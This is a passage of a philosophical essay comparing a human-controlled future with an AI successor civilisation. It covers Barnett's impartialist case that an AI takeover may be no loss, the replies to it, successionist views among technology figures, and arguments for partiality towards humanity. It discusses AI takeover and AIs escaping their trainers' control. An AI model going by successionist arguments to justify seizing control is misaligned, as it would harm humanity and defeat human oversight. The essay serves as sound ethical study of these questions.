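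Let H be the value of a future under human control and A the value of one under AI control, leaving aside what happens to people now alive. The loss from the asteroid is H, and the loss from the takeover is H − A. If the two futures are equally good, the takeover is no loss to an impartialist, and if A is greater, it is a gain.

Barnett thinks the value of a long delay is unclear, and plausibly close to zero, for a total utilitarian. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, delay has drawbacks as well as benefits, since it postpones whatever advanced AI could do for them. He finds a long delay clearly good only under what he calls human species preservationism, the view that the continued existence of the human species matters most. He calls this view speciesist because it discriminates by species and rules out an equally valuable AI civilisation from the start. He agrees that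 extinction would be very bad, mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, but he does not think it would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

Barnett's argument requires an AI future to be worth almost as much as a human future, or more. Suppose a human future would last a billion years, an AI future would be worth 1% less, and a delay would reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. The delay would then gain 1% of 1% of the human future's value, or 100,000 years' worth. An impartial longtermist with no preference for humans should therefore accept a delay of decades. If she thought the AI future would be 1% better, she would have just as strong a reason to hurry. She therefore needs a view about which future would be better on average, and she is open to the charge of speciesism only if she bases that view on species membership.

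The value of H is uncertain too. JKM (2026) made this point in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, addressed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and usually profess impartiality. JKM guesses that humanity has so far done more harm than good because of factory farming, and worries that surviving humans might spread it to other planets or create digital beings that suffer. One reader, Nick Laing, replied that he was very happy for longtermists to have a special bias towards humans. He suggested having one school of research that serves human interests and another that tries to be completely impartial. JKM was disappointed that anyone in the movement would defend the bias outright.

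### What an AI civilisation might be worth

An impartialist could still expect A to be lower because AIs might not be conscious. If nobody in the AI civilisation feels anything, it contains no welfare on many accounts of what welfare is. Barnett thinks it more likely that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that most theories of consciousness are based on ways of processing information that machines could share.

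A commenter named Rohin replied that both octopuses and humans evolved, and that evolution had to fit learning and thinking into the same brain. Pain and pleasure may be how it did so. Engineers can separate learning from thinking, so an AI might never need anything like pain. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that something like this is right, and called the number very made-up.

Rohin's main worry was that we know some humans want to increase everyone's welfare, but we don't know what an AI that took over would want. He illustrated this with a toy model that has a million possible sets of values. Humans hold a random sample of them, which happens to include Rohin's, and an AI that shares human preferences gives his values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI draws a new sample. If it ends up with S sets of values, the chance that Rohin's are among them is S in a million, and if they are,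 they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore one in a million however large S is, a thousandth of what they get from the AI that shares human preferences. He said the same argument could be made with utilitarianism in place of his own values.

Barnett answered that ordinary generations also replace one another, and nobody knows what their grandchildren will value. Utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago. Rohin replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his. Barnett's better answer is that the emergence of utilitarianism may not depend on luck. "Try to create lots of good conscious experiences" is a fairly simple idea that many kinds of conscious beings might arrive at, and AIs will learn human moral concepts from human text. Rohin accepted that his model did not capture his own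 view on this point. He still thought that humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that AIs may lack some of these.

Another commenter, Ryan, disagreed with Barnett about where most value would come from. Barnett had argued that most people are not utilitarians and that, if AI does what humans want, they will mainly use it to consume more. Economics would then determine whether conscious beings come into existence, much as it would under unaligned AI. Ryan expects nearly all value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. In his example, 10% of people want to use computers to create good lives, while 90% compete for status by buying fine land or the best-looking stars. The majority has little use for computing power, so the minority can buy most of it cheaply. A small number of altruists could then account for most of the good in the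 universe, so Ryan thinks the important question is whether AIs would include a similar group.

Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons. That is correct on utilitarian grounds, but Ryan's point was about quantity. He argued that around 10 billion humans enjoying themselves would produce very little welfare compared with computers full of happy minds. He added that even two agents who set out to create good experiences might disagree about which are best, so one might easily produce 100 times less value by the other's standards with the same computing power.

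However, Ryan's "standards" are ultimately the preferences he would endorse after reflection, and he expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to them than AIs would. This is a kind of partiality towards one's own values, not a purely impartial concern for welfare. "Speciesism" is the wrong name for it, because it does not favour human beneficiaries. Ryan would be glad to see the universe full of happy digital minds.

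### Whether the uncertainty is symmetric

Barnett's general reply is that all of this could go either way. AIs might care less about welfare than humans do, or more. Even if they were only 70% likely to be conscious, the figure he uses, they might be more conscious than humans or produce more welfare from the same matter. At that probability, an AI future would need to be worth about 1.43 times as much as a human one, if the AIs were conscious, to have the same expected value. That multiple is not absurd given Bostrom's estimates for digital minds, although humans who stayed in control could create digital minds too.

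The symmetry is less convincing for motives. Barnett points out that humans have many intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as wanting to leave wild habitats alone, and that AIs may not share them. Rohin replies that AIs may also lack the intuitions that support utilitarianism, and that an AI with neither kind would still not be a utilitarian.

Barnett's case also depends on unaligned AIs being fairly mild. He expects companies to keep training their systems to behave in human-compatible ways, so he compares such AIs to employees who are docile and fit into the culture but do not share their employer's exact preferences. Rohin suggested that this might amount to saying that alignment had been fairly successful. An AI that took control against its trainers' wishes would also not be acting like a docile employee, so its training would be weaker evidence that it would treat anyone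 well afterwards. JKM suspects that AIs may be nicer than humans but admits that they may not stay nice after a takeover.

Even if the two futures are equally good on average, keeping human control for now has a further advantage. Ryan notes that humans who keep control can always create AIs with the preferences they want later, whereas a takeover may be permanent. Suppose human control is worth H = 100 and AI control is worth A, which is equally likely to be 40 or 160. A takeover now is worth 100 on average, the same as permanent human control. If people first find out the value of A, they can hand over if it is 160 and keep control if it is 40, for an average of 130. The extra 30 is an impartial reason to wait. It disappears if people could never find out, or if a strong enough group preference would make them refuse to hand over even after learning that A was 160.

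Barnett is right that we shouldn't treat an AI civilisation as worthless just because we don't know what AIs will value. But the arguments about motives and reversibility both favour delay, and neither depends on species membership. Ryan remarked that if he shared Barnett's expectations, he would campaign for humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully constructed successor. This is much closer to Shiller's proposal than to accepting whichever AI happens to take over.

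### Who welcomes replacement, and who would accept it

Some people in the technology industry hold successionist views. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for disagreeing that digital minds should be allowed to take over. Samuel also attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is a torch carrying this flame, and that AI might carry it much further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but because the audience was invited, their presence is weak evidence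 of how common the view is at those companies.

Faggella's argument is impartial in form, since it depends on how much consciousness and value there will be and not on whose they are. Other successionists appeal to kinship. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said of AI, "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly called future machines our progeny and "mind children". If they are right, handing over the world to AI is what parents do for their children, and a person can favour it out of loyalty to her own. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and appeals to neither welfare nor kinship. He has written that the movement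 has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Being reconciled to replacement is different from wanting it. One AI company researcher at Samuel's table said it was okay if humans did not survive, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. He took comfort in what would remain, which does not require thinking that humans ought to go. Landymore conflates these attitudes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The headline attributes a hope to people whom the article describes as "pretty okay with" the prospect.

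A supporter of Home can consistently accept Successor as a fallback. If she gives each descendant's welfare three times the weight of a stranger's, Home is worth 1,500 billion to her, Successor 1,200 billion, and an empty universe zero. She would oppose Shiller's proposal, but if humanity were dying out anyway, she would have a strong reason to help good successors get started. She would welcome replacement while Home is still available only if she ranked Successor first.

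### Why such views might spread

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but his main argument is about why people come to believe it. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is distressing. So are the prospect of becoming obsolete, the dread of extinction, the fear of being on the wrong side of history, and the clash between warnings about AI and the long-standing belief that technology makes life better. People combine and alter the ideas around them, and the combinations that relieve this distress tend to catch on. Successionism relieves a good deal of it by letting the builders see themselves as heroes and their replacement by AI as progress.

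If this account is correct, the popularity of successionism among people who build AI is poor evidence that successionism is true, since the idea would appeal to them either way. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development. Researchers could check this by comparing how often people inside and outside the industry hold successionist views, but he does not do so. Such a comparison could not show that the view is false, because a comforting belief may also be correct. Kulveit says he is setting aside the question of whether these ideologies are true, and he puts his direct objections in an appendix. One is that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably have to get their way by force or trickery. Shiller's proposal avoids this objection only if people come to agree with it.

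A commenter on Kulveit's essay complained that someone could write a very similar one about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has some of the same concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads. Attachment to humanity can be explained in similar ways, since Singer and de Lazari-Radek attribute loyalty to kin to natural selection, and the thought that our descendants will carry on our work is also comforting. Kulveit advises people to pause when a surprisingly elegant answer casts them as enlightened or heroic. An AI developer who follows this advice would still need to decide whether artificial minds can be conscious and whether their welfare should count as much as her grandchildren's.

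## The case for humans siding with humans

Shiller and Barnett both treat a preference for humans as a bias, and Shiller likens it to favouring one's own sex or race. Bernard Williams, who also objected to translating people's deepest commitments into units of universal good, thought the comparison with racism was a mistake and defended siding with humans in *The Human Prejudice*. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and notes that even Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's sharpest critics, called Williams's essay the most sophisticated defence of its view. The essay is mostly about how people treat animals, but it ends with a story about intelligent aliens, which brings its argument close to the choice between Home and Successor.

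### No cosmic measure of importance

Williams starts by observing that almost every Renaissance writer on human nature assumed that humans have a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Writers who celebrated human dignity, in a tradition that began with Petrarch, thought the measure was high. Martin Luther thought that humans were wretched and fallen, but that their condition mattered absolutely because it mattered to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on the vastness of space and the smallness of the Earth, made the same assumption but put the measure close to zero.

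Williams thinks there is no test of cosmic significance for humans to pass or fail, because the universe has no point of view. People who find human life absurd because it fails such a test have overlooked this. Human activities can still matter from the point of view of humans. Someone who puts humans first need only mean that humans are more important *to us*, which Williams considers hardly surprising. His reason for putting humans first is therefore agent-relative.

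This answers people who think that favouring humans must rest on a belief in their absolute importance. It is less effective against impartialists, because they can also do without a cosmic viewpoint. A teaching outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that a person who says humans are not more important is also judging from a human point of view, and can take the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics. Grau largely accepts this, saying that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, except that her values have no firmer foundation than his.

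### Being human as a reason

Critics also complain that "it's a human being" is no more of a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that few racists relied on a bare appeal to race. At first they discriminated without needing to explain themselves to like-minded people. When they did have to explain, they made claims about intelligence or moral weakness. Such claims could at least count as reasons, but they were false and helped to sustain the system.

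People openly support human rights, and when they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they mobilise as many resources as they can without asking what those people are like. They don't usually cite some further property that makes humans worth rescuing, and Williams doubts that citing one would help. Humans have languages, literatures and technologies that build on earlier ones, but he asks what this has to do with eating other animals and not people, or with killing insects to protect crops. It would be relevant if it were simply better for culture to flourish than for insects to do the amazing things they do. He thinks that claim brings back the idea of a cosmic score, a measure of value independent of anyone's point of view.

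He makes the same objection to personism, the view that being a person, with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, matters regardless of species. If these capacities matter because we value them, then humanity matters too, because we also value it. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the personist is again appealing to absolute importance.

Savulescu, as Grau reports him, answers that we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, whether or not we care. He objects that if reasons depend on what people care about, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Williams did hold that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motivations. But Grau points out that these motivations include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion,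 and that imagination and reflection can change them, so an indifferent parent may well have a reason to care. Grau adds that if some reasons are independent of motivation, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. That is possible, but neither he nor Savulescu gives an argument that settles which such reasons exist.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, test Williams's claim by changing who is in the burning building. They think the case for using every available resource to save the humans inside is much weaker if those humans are permanently unconscious. They then put a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person in another, and judge that a rescuer who can reach only one room ought to save the alien. If the human is a person too, they find it plausible that the rescuer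 may save the human. On their reading, Williams's example is persuasive mostly because the humans in it are persons, but being human may also count when the choice is between persons. The case with two persons is the closest to Home and Successor, provided that the successors are persons.

Other practices suggest that being human counts for something even without personhood. The philosopher Cora Diamond observed that we don't eat our dead, though a corpse has no mental capacities. Elizabeth Anderson observed that a child has a right to learn a language, but a chimpanzee capable of learning one does not. Jeff McMahan, who thinks that a being's own characteristics should determine how we treat it, admits that he would find it difficult to justify treating human and animal bodies differently. He asks whether we should doubt the theory because of the practices or the practices because of the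 theory. Even if we should trust the practices over the theory, respect for the dead is a poor guide to how much being human should weigh against the welfare of billions of living persons.

### The observer who feels everything

Utilitarians such as Singer say that suffering matters wherever it occurs. They often imagine an ideal observer who corrects for our narrow sympathies by taking in all suffering equally. Williams replies that we have to care unequally to stay sane. He argues that anyone who felt every creature's suffering as vividly as her own, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable, and would annihilate the planet if she acted on it.

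Singer and Savulescu replied that an ideal observer would take in happiness as well as suffering, and Singer said that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose annihilation. Grau doubts that this happiness would console the observer much. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a world of happy people if doing so requires torturing one small child.

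Grau's comparison makes it hard to treat the observer as a model for how people should feel. But impartial aggregation doesn't require anyone to feel everything at once. Harsanyi's observer imagines having an equal chance of living each life, rather than living all of them together, and the anonymity condition doesn't involve an observer.

### Benevolent aliens

Williams thinks the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue with us or ask us to justify ourselves. He then imagines aliens who can do both. If they arrive intending to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. It would be harder to know what to do about aliens who are kind but unforgettably disgusting and want to live closely with us.

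In his most important case, the aliens are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable. They have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much cultural autonomy or assertion of one's own species leads to conflict. They therefore propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would call on people to defend humanity, much as Basque separatists call on Basques to defend their identity. Both appeal to loyalty to a group, which is an ethical idea even for people who reject it. Williams thinks we already use the idea of loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely put it into words because no other creature on Earth can appeal to membership of its own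 species.

The collaborators would have to appeal to principles that humans and aliens share. Williams allows that such principles may exist, and that following them might mean only a non-aggression pact and living apart. But if the two species are to live together, shared principles may not protect human peculiarities, and the collaborators would be right by those principles. Williams then imagines that the aliens, who know human history thoroughly, conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A collaborator who hesitated then could not be sure that her reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

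Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever conclude that humanity had to be removed. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the instinct to side with his species. Savulescu said people could resist out of self-interest, which can give them reasons that compete with moral ones. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone with universal moral principles could justify resistance on *moral* grounds. Savulescu also accepted that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

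So the story will not move someone who shares Singer's view, because it was meant to show what that view implies, and Singer accepts the implication. For anyone less certain, it shows how much a utilitarian might have to give up. But it does not show that everyone with universal principles would have to give up as much, because some universal principles forbid killing people to improve the world.

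### The alien fleet

The blogger Scott Alexander relies on principles of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He would still feel some resistance to AI successors even if they were conscious, distinct individuals who cared about art and philosophy. To find out why, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams like ours. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, who had called Elon Musk a speciesist, would say that humans should defeat the aliens if they could do so by some clever trick.

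He explains this verdict by appealing to the rights to life, liberty and property. Aliens who want to exterminate us are not as superior as they think, and we should stop them. He compares us to a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out her people, and it would be very strange to call her a racist.

Williams's appeal to loyalty and Alexander's appeal to rights both support fighting the alien fleet, but they support different conclusions when humans are the attackers. Suppose humans set out to exterminate peaceful aliens and take their planet, and one human warns the aliens in time. She has been disloyal to her species, but it is hard to believe that she has acted wrongly. If loyalty gives her any reason to keep quiet, the aliens' rights easily outweigh it. In the original case, too, rights are probably the main reason to fight.

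They can also explain much of the resistance to Williams's managers. The aliens cause no pain, but they intend to change people's minds and cultures without asking, which violates those people's liberty. A person with no special loyalty to humans could resist on these grounds, and she would object just as strongly if humans tried to do the same to the aliens.

Now suppose that the newcomers use no force and take nobody's property, and that they are such good company that people choose, without pressure or deception, to have fewer children. After a few centuries the last human dies of old age. Nobody has lost life, liberty or property, so anyone who still objects needs some other reason, and loyalty to humanity could be one. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not want to replace us by force, so he has much less to object to in this case.

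Property rights also don't determine what owners should do with their property. If humans own the resources in the original example, nobody may seize those resources to bring about Successor. But the owners may give them away, and having a right to keep something is not a reason to keep it. The humans choosing between Home and Successor could respect everyone's rights either way, so they would still have to decide whether to side with their own kind.

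### The comparison with racism

Critics ask why, if loyalty to one's own kind can be a good reason, a racist could not appeal to it too. Williams found that racists rationalise their preference, while people who favour humans appeal simply to being human. Savulescu thinks this difference is an accident, because racists could have appealed to race alone, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that he admitted the difference did not prove that the preference for humans is free of prejudice. Grau is right about what Williams meant, but this gives Williams no reply to a racist who makes no false claims and says only that his race is his own.

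Williams also pointed out that women and people of colour can speak for themselves. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, whereas with animals that is the only question there can be. This difference between racism and the way people treat animals is real, but it does not apply to intelligent successors, who could ask for a justification as well as any human can.

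Savulescu's other complaint is that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. Grau, who follows Diamond and Raimond Gaita, replies that "human being" is an everyday concept, older than biology, with values built into it. He notes that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, also takes Williams to mean more than a biological category. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects we would not be very bothered. Grau agrees, and says we would still count our silicon neighbours as human.

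This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since it shows that people can care about humanity without caring about chromosomes. It is an incomplete answer to the charge of racism, because racial categories are also older than genetics, and people have built values into them too, many of them vile. Williams accepted that people can argue about the merits of any loyalty to a group, and he mentioned the lies and violence that often accompany such loyalties.

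He also noticed that many critically minded people oppose such loyalty in dominant groups but support it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He left the reason open, but one plausible explanation is that loyalty helps a weaker group protect its members from domination. If so, part of our sympathy for the human resisters may come from the aliens being stronger. In the choice between Home and Successor, humans control the resources and decide who will exist, so that part of our sympathy would not apply to them.

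### Which ties justify partiality

To separate loyalty to humanity from loyalty to a race, a defender of Home must explain which ties make partiality reasonable. Pugh and colleagues describe a pier with two people drowning on one side and one on the other. In their view, you may save the one instead of the two strangers if he is your brother, but not merely because he shares your sex or race. On their account, a reason of partiality comes from an attachment that is valuable in itself, not only for what it brings about.

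John Cottingham proposed that a form of partiality is legitimate if most plausible plans for human flourishing must include it. Favouring friends and family passes this test, but evidence suggests that people flourish more when they give up racial partiality. Pugh and colleagues object that, by this test, racial discrimination would be acceptable in a world where it helped people to flourish. They instead draw on Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny, who justify partiality by appeal to relationships that are valuable for their own sake.

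In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, Kolodny (2010) discusses at length which relationships have this value. He looks to the encounters that make up a relationship, and thinks a long relationship amounts to more than their sum. Simon Keller instead finds the reason for partiality in the importance of the individual people to whom we stand in special relationships. On his view, a man who helps his brother is responding to the brother himself.

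Both accounts can explain partiality towards friends and brothers. Most humans never meet, so Kolodny's encounters give them little reason to favour one another. Keller's account grounds the reason in each person's importance, but it still needs a special relationship to explain why a human rescuer should respond more strongly to a human stranger than to an alien one. *Partiality and Meaning* (2025) argues that friendship and love differ from racist commitments because a life gains meaning from overcoming one's own limitations to connect with things of value outside oneself. Attachment to all of humanity could meet that standard for someone who had previously cared only about her own family or nation. But if she then came to care equally about aliens, she would seem to have gone further in the same direction.

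Nations are a useful test because they fall between families and species. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring one's own nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or favouring one's race, which most people condemn. Members of a nation, like members of a species, are mostly strangers to one another, but Hurka appeals to the value of the history that members of a nation share. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan lists other things that may bind them, including territory, ethnic origin, language, religion, political institutions and customs.

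Humanity has fewer of these ties than most nations. Humans share a planet and a common ancestry, but they speak thousands of languages and have never had one government. Still, Pugh and colleagues suggest that all humans, and only humans, share the part of their biological and cultural past in which they developed the capacities that set them apart from other animals. A racial group as such has no comparable history of its own, since all humans share that one. Some racial groups do share a history of struggle against oppression, which could help explain why their solidarity seems more defensible than the loyalty of their oppressors.

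The difficulty is that nobody now alive took part in the origin of language. People inherited the results, just as a citizen inherits a constitution that her ancestors fought for. If inheriting a history is enough to create a tie, human descendants in the far future could have one with us. However, other beings who inherited our culture without our ancestry could perhaps have one too.

Pugh and colleagues say that reasons of partiality towards humanity are weak, and that we may have to satisfy our duties to all persons first. They add that Cottingham and Scheffler are sceptical of partiality towards humanity even on their own accounts of partiality. McMahan doubts that the tie between humans has any value in itself, and says that even if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans than for others. If "marginally more" means giving each human's welfare 1.1 times the normal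 weight, Home is worth 550 billion, still less than half of Successor's 1,200 billion. Even a smaller Successor future, with 10 billion beings at 60 each, would be worth more, at 600 billion. Partiality of this strength would decide the choice in Home's favour only if the two futures were otherwise almost equally good.

The tie may also matter in some situations but not others. According to *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, some relationships, including shared nationality, give people reasons to favour each other only in certain contexts or with respect to certain goods. For example, a country might reasonably spend more on its own schools than on foreign ones without being entitled to kill foreigners to protect its citizens. If shared humanity works this way, people could favour a human future when allocating their own resources but still have no right to destroy an existing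 civilisation of successors.

### From favouring humans to wanting more of them

The cases of burning buildings and drowning strangers involve people who already exist. Someone who would save her sister before a stranger doesn't therefore have a reason to want more sisters. Similarly, someone who would save a human before an alien may not care whether any humans exist in a thousand years. Accounts of partiality based on personal relationships are especially hard to extend to future people, because nobody has met the 10 billion people of the Home future, and there are not yet any particular individuals among them to respond to.

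Williams's resisters are defending a way of life as well as the people now alive. Loyalty to a group can include wanting the group to continue, as when a Basque separatist wants there to be Basques after she is dead, which she usually does. Williams is persuasive that this attitude is familiar and coherent. A person can prefer Home for this reason without believing that humans matter to the universe or being mistaken about the successors' welfare.

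But Williams gives no reason for people who lack this loyalty to acquire it. On his own account of reasons, Singer has no reason to side with humanity if sound deliberation could not lead him to do so from his existing motivations. Williams's argument therefore supports a permission to choose Home much better than it supports a requirement. To go further, a defender of Home would have to explain why the continuation of humanity is worth wanting. G. A. Cohen, whose views Pugh and colleagues compare with Williams's, thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better.

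## The case for keeping what we are attached to

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) calls his bias towards existing valuable things conservative, although he was a Marxist and did not mean the word in a party-political sense.

Cohen explains this by comparing two ways of adding the same value. Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 5. It could keep it and add another worth 5, or destroy it to get a replacement worth 10. The total is 10 either way, so someone who only wants to maximise value has no preference. If the replacement were worth 11, she would want the museum to destroy the old painting. Cohen thinks we have a reason to keep the old painting in both cases. In his view, a person who happily replaces a fine statue with a slightly better one treats the original as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", when she should have cared about the statue itself.

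This reason can be outweighed. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes Cohen's warning that readers should not expect him to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with other truths.

Humanity is an existing thing of value, so Cohen's principle gives people a reason to preserve it even if better successors could replace it. The principle protects only what exists now, and neither the 10 billion descendants in the Home future nor the 20 billion successors exist yet, so it gives no reason to favour one group's welfare over the other's. A conservative who thinks we should choose Home must therefore believe that preserving humanity matters enough to outweigh the loss of 700 billion units of welfare, and Cohen gives her no way to measure how much it matters.

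Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we shouldn't care about valuable things only for the sake of their value, but doubts that this alone justifies keeping them. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet nobody has a reason to prolong it when a better one is available. People may be sorry to lose a sandcastle, but they have no reason to preserve it forever. Cohen needs to explain why we have reason to keep humanity even if something better could replace it, as we might with a statue but not with a sensation.

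### Valuing something and believing it valuable

Attachment may explain the difference. Scheffler's *Why worry about future generations?* (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future depend on what we already value and on our disposition to preserve it. When he presented drafts of the book in lectures at Oxford in 2015, he distinguished valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Nebel, for example, does not value opera or Slavic literature, but thinks it would be wrong to let them be destroyed if he could easily prevent it.

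On Scheffler's account, a person who values something believes it is valuable, is emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and sees herself as having special reasons to act on its behalf. If she values a rug that has been in her family for generations, she will be upset if moths ruin it. She also has reasons to look after it that strangers do not have, and that she does not have for other antique rugs, however fine.

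Scheffler thinks that this kind of attachment requires acquaintance, so people can form it only with things that exist or have existed. For example, nobody can value future friends in the way she values the friends she already has. Everyone who values anything is therefore biased, to some extent, towards existing things. This account also deals with Nebel's example of sensations, since people enjoy them without becoming attached to them.

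If our reason to keep something comes from our attachment to it, only people who have the attachment have the reason. Nebel objects that we would have reason to save a great work of art or an ecosystem even if nobody had ever appreciated it. He suggests that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we have reason to preserve them when and because this is good for them. He adds a claim many philosophers accept, that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing. Ending a friendship is then bad for that friendship, but never beginning a better one isn't bad for any friendship, because the better one never exists.

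Nebel's proposal could support Home. If humanity is something that can fare well or badly, replacing it would be bad for it, while successors who never existed would lose nothing. But it is hard to say whether humanity has a good of its own, apart from the good of individual humans, and Nebel leaves room for disagreement about which things have a good of their own.

### Four reasons to care about future generations

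Hilary Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's book, sets out the four kinds of reason he gives for caring about people who will live after us:

- **Love.** Many people love humanity. Someone who does will be distressed at the prospect of its destruction, as she would be if a person she loved were in danger.
- **Interest.** Many activities would have less value if humanity did not survive long after us. A philosopher, for example, wants to contribute to a discussion that others will continue, and would be disappointed to learn that she had been writing a private diary.
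- **Valuation.** Extinction would also destroy other things that people value, such as beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes.
- **Reciprocity.** Future generations depend on us for their existence and their living conditions, and we depend on them for the value of much of what we do. Scheffler thinks this is enough like an exchange of favours to give us reasons of the same kind, even though later people cannot cause anything to happen now.

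Only the reasons of love clearly require our successors to be human. Artificial beings might also sing, make friends, tell jokes, and read and answer the philosopher's work. The other three reasons count heavily against Successor only if its inhabitants would not carry on what humans had been doing.

In an earlier book, Scheffler supported his view of our interest in the future with *The Children of Men*, P. D. James's novel in which people can no longer have children. Its characters lose interest in many normal activities. Yet none of us treats it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will be dead before long. Scheffler concluded that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

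Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, shows that this doesn't follow. He imagines someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having all the fruit is worth 110 to her. Losing the apples lowers this to 100, because the oranges are enough to keep her alive. If she then loses the oranges, she dies, and the value falls to 0. This doesn't show that the oranges were worth 100 and the apples only 10, because she might have lost the oranges first. The characters in the novel likewise face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, and perhaps only the combination is catastrophic. Hiller adds that they hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, so self-interest explains part of the collapse.

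This undermines Scheffler's claim that we care more about future people than about ourselves. But his reasons of interest require only that much of what we do would lose some of its value if humanity were about to end. Hiller doubts even this. He agrees with Susan Wolf that people who knew they were the last could still find value in living. That seems right, but they would probably have to give up some projects, such as research that would take a century to finish.

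### Acting without a theory of population

Philosophers who study population ethics have not agreed on how to rank futures with different numbers of people. Scheffler thinks that our reasons for wanting humanity to survive do not depend on their agreeing. Someone who loves humanity, or who values music and wants people to go on making it, already has a reason to prevent extinction, whichever ranking is correct. Scheffler also asks why anyone should be moved by a ranking even if philosophers did agree on one.

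He also thinks theories of this kind misdescribe what people want. In his view, our attachments support a desire for the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, with each generation living in conditions that allow it to flourish. This is more specific than a general concern for the welfare of future people, which he thinks our attachments do not support. He still gives beneficence, or concern for people's welfare as such, some role in thinking about the future.

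This is a good reason not to wait for a complete theory before trying to prevent extinction. It helps less in choosing between futures in which humanity survives. Suppose one policy would lead to 5 billion descendants at a welfare level of 80, and another to 10 billion at 50. The chain of generations continues either way, and people may flourish in both cases, so love of humanity does not settle which policy is better. Choosing between them still requires a view about how numbers and welfare combine.

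### Homeland, Earth and humanity

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value in it. A person can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, calls these particular value and personal value and lists them as separate grounds for his bias. Particular value gives everyone a reason to preserve the thing, while personal value gives an agent-relative reason, which applies only to those who stand in the right relation to it.

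Suppose villagers must leave their valley because engineers plan to flood it, and the government offers them another that is slightly greener and more fertile. The old valley has personal value for the villagers because they grew up there and their grandparents lived there. A visitor without this tie may still think it wrong to destroy the valley, with its old terraces and woods, in exchange for a slightly better one.

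Cohen's third idea was that people must accept some things as given and should not try to shape or control everything. Switzer (2023), in *Placed*, argues that place is the "given" Cohen was trying to describe. She means a sense of place that many peoples shared before conquest and colonial settlement, and that many still hold to as they resist both. For someone who sees her homeland this way, even asking whether another valley would be better may be a mistake.

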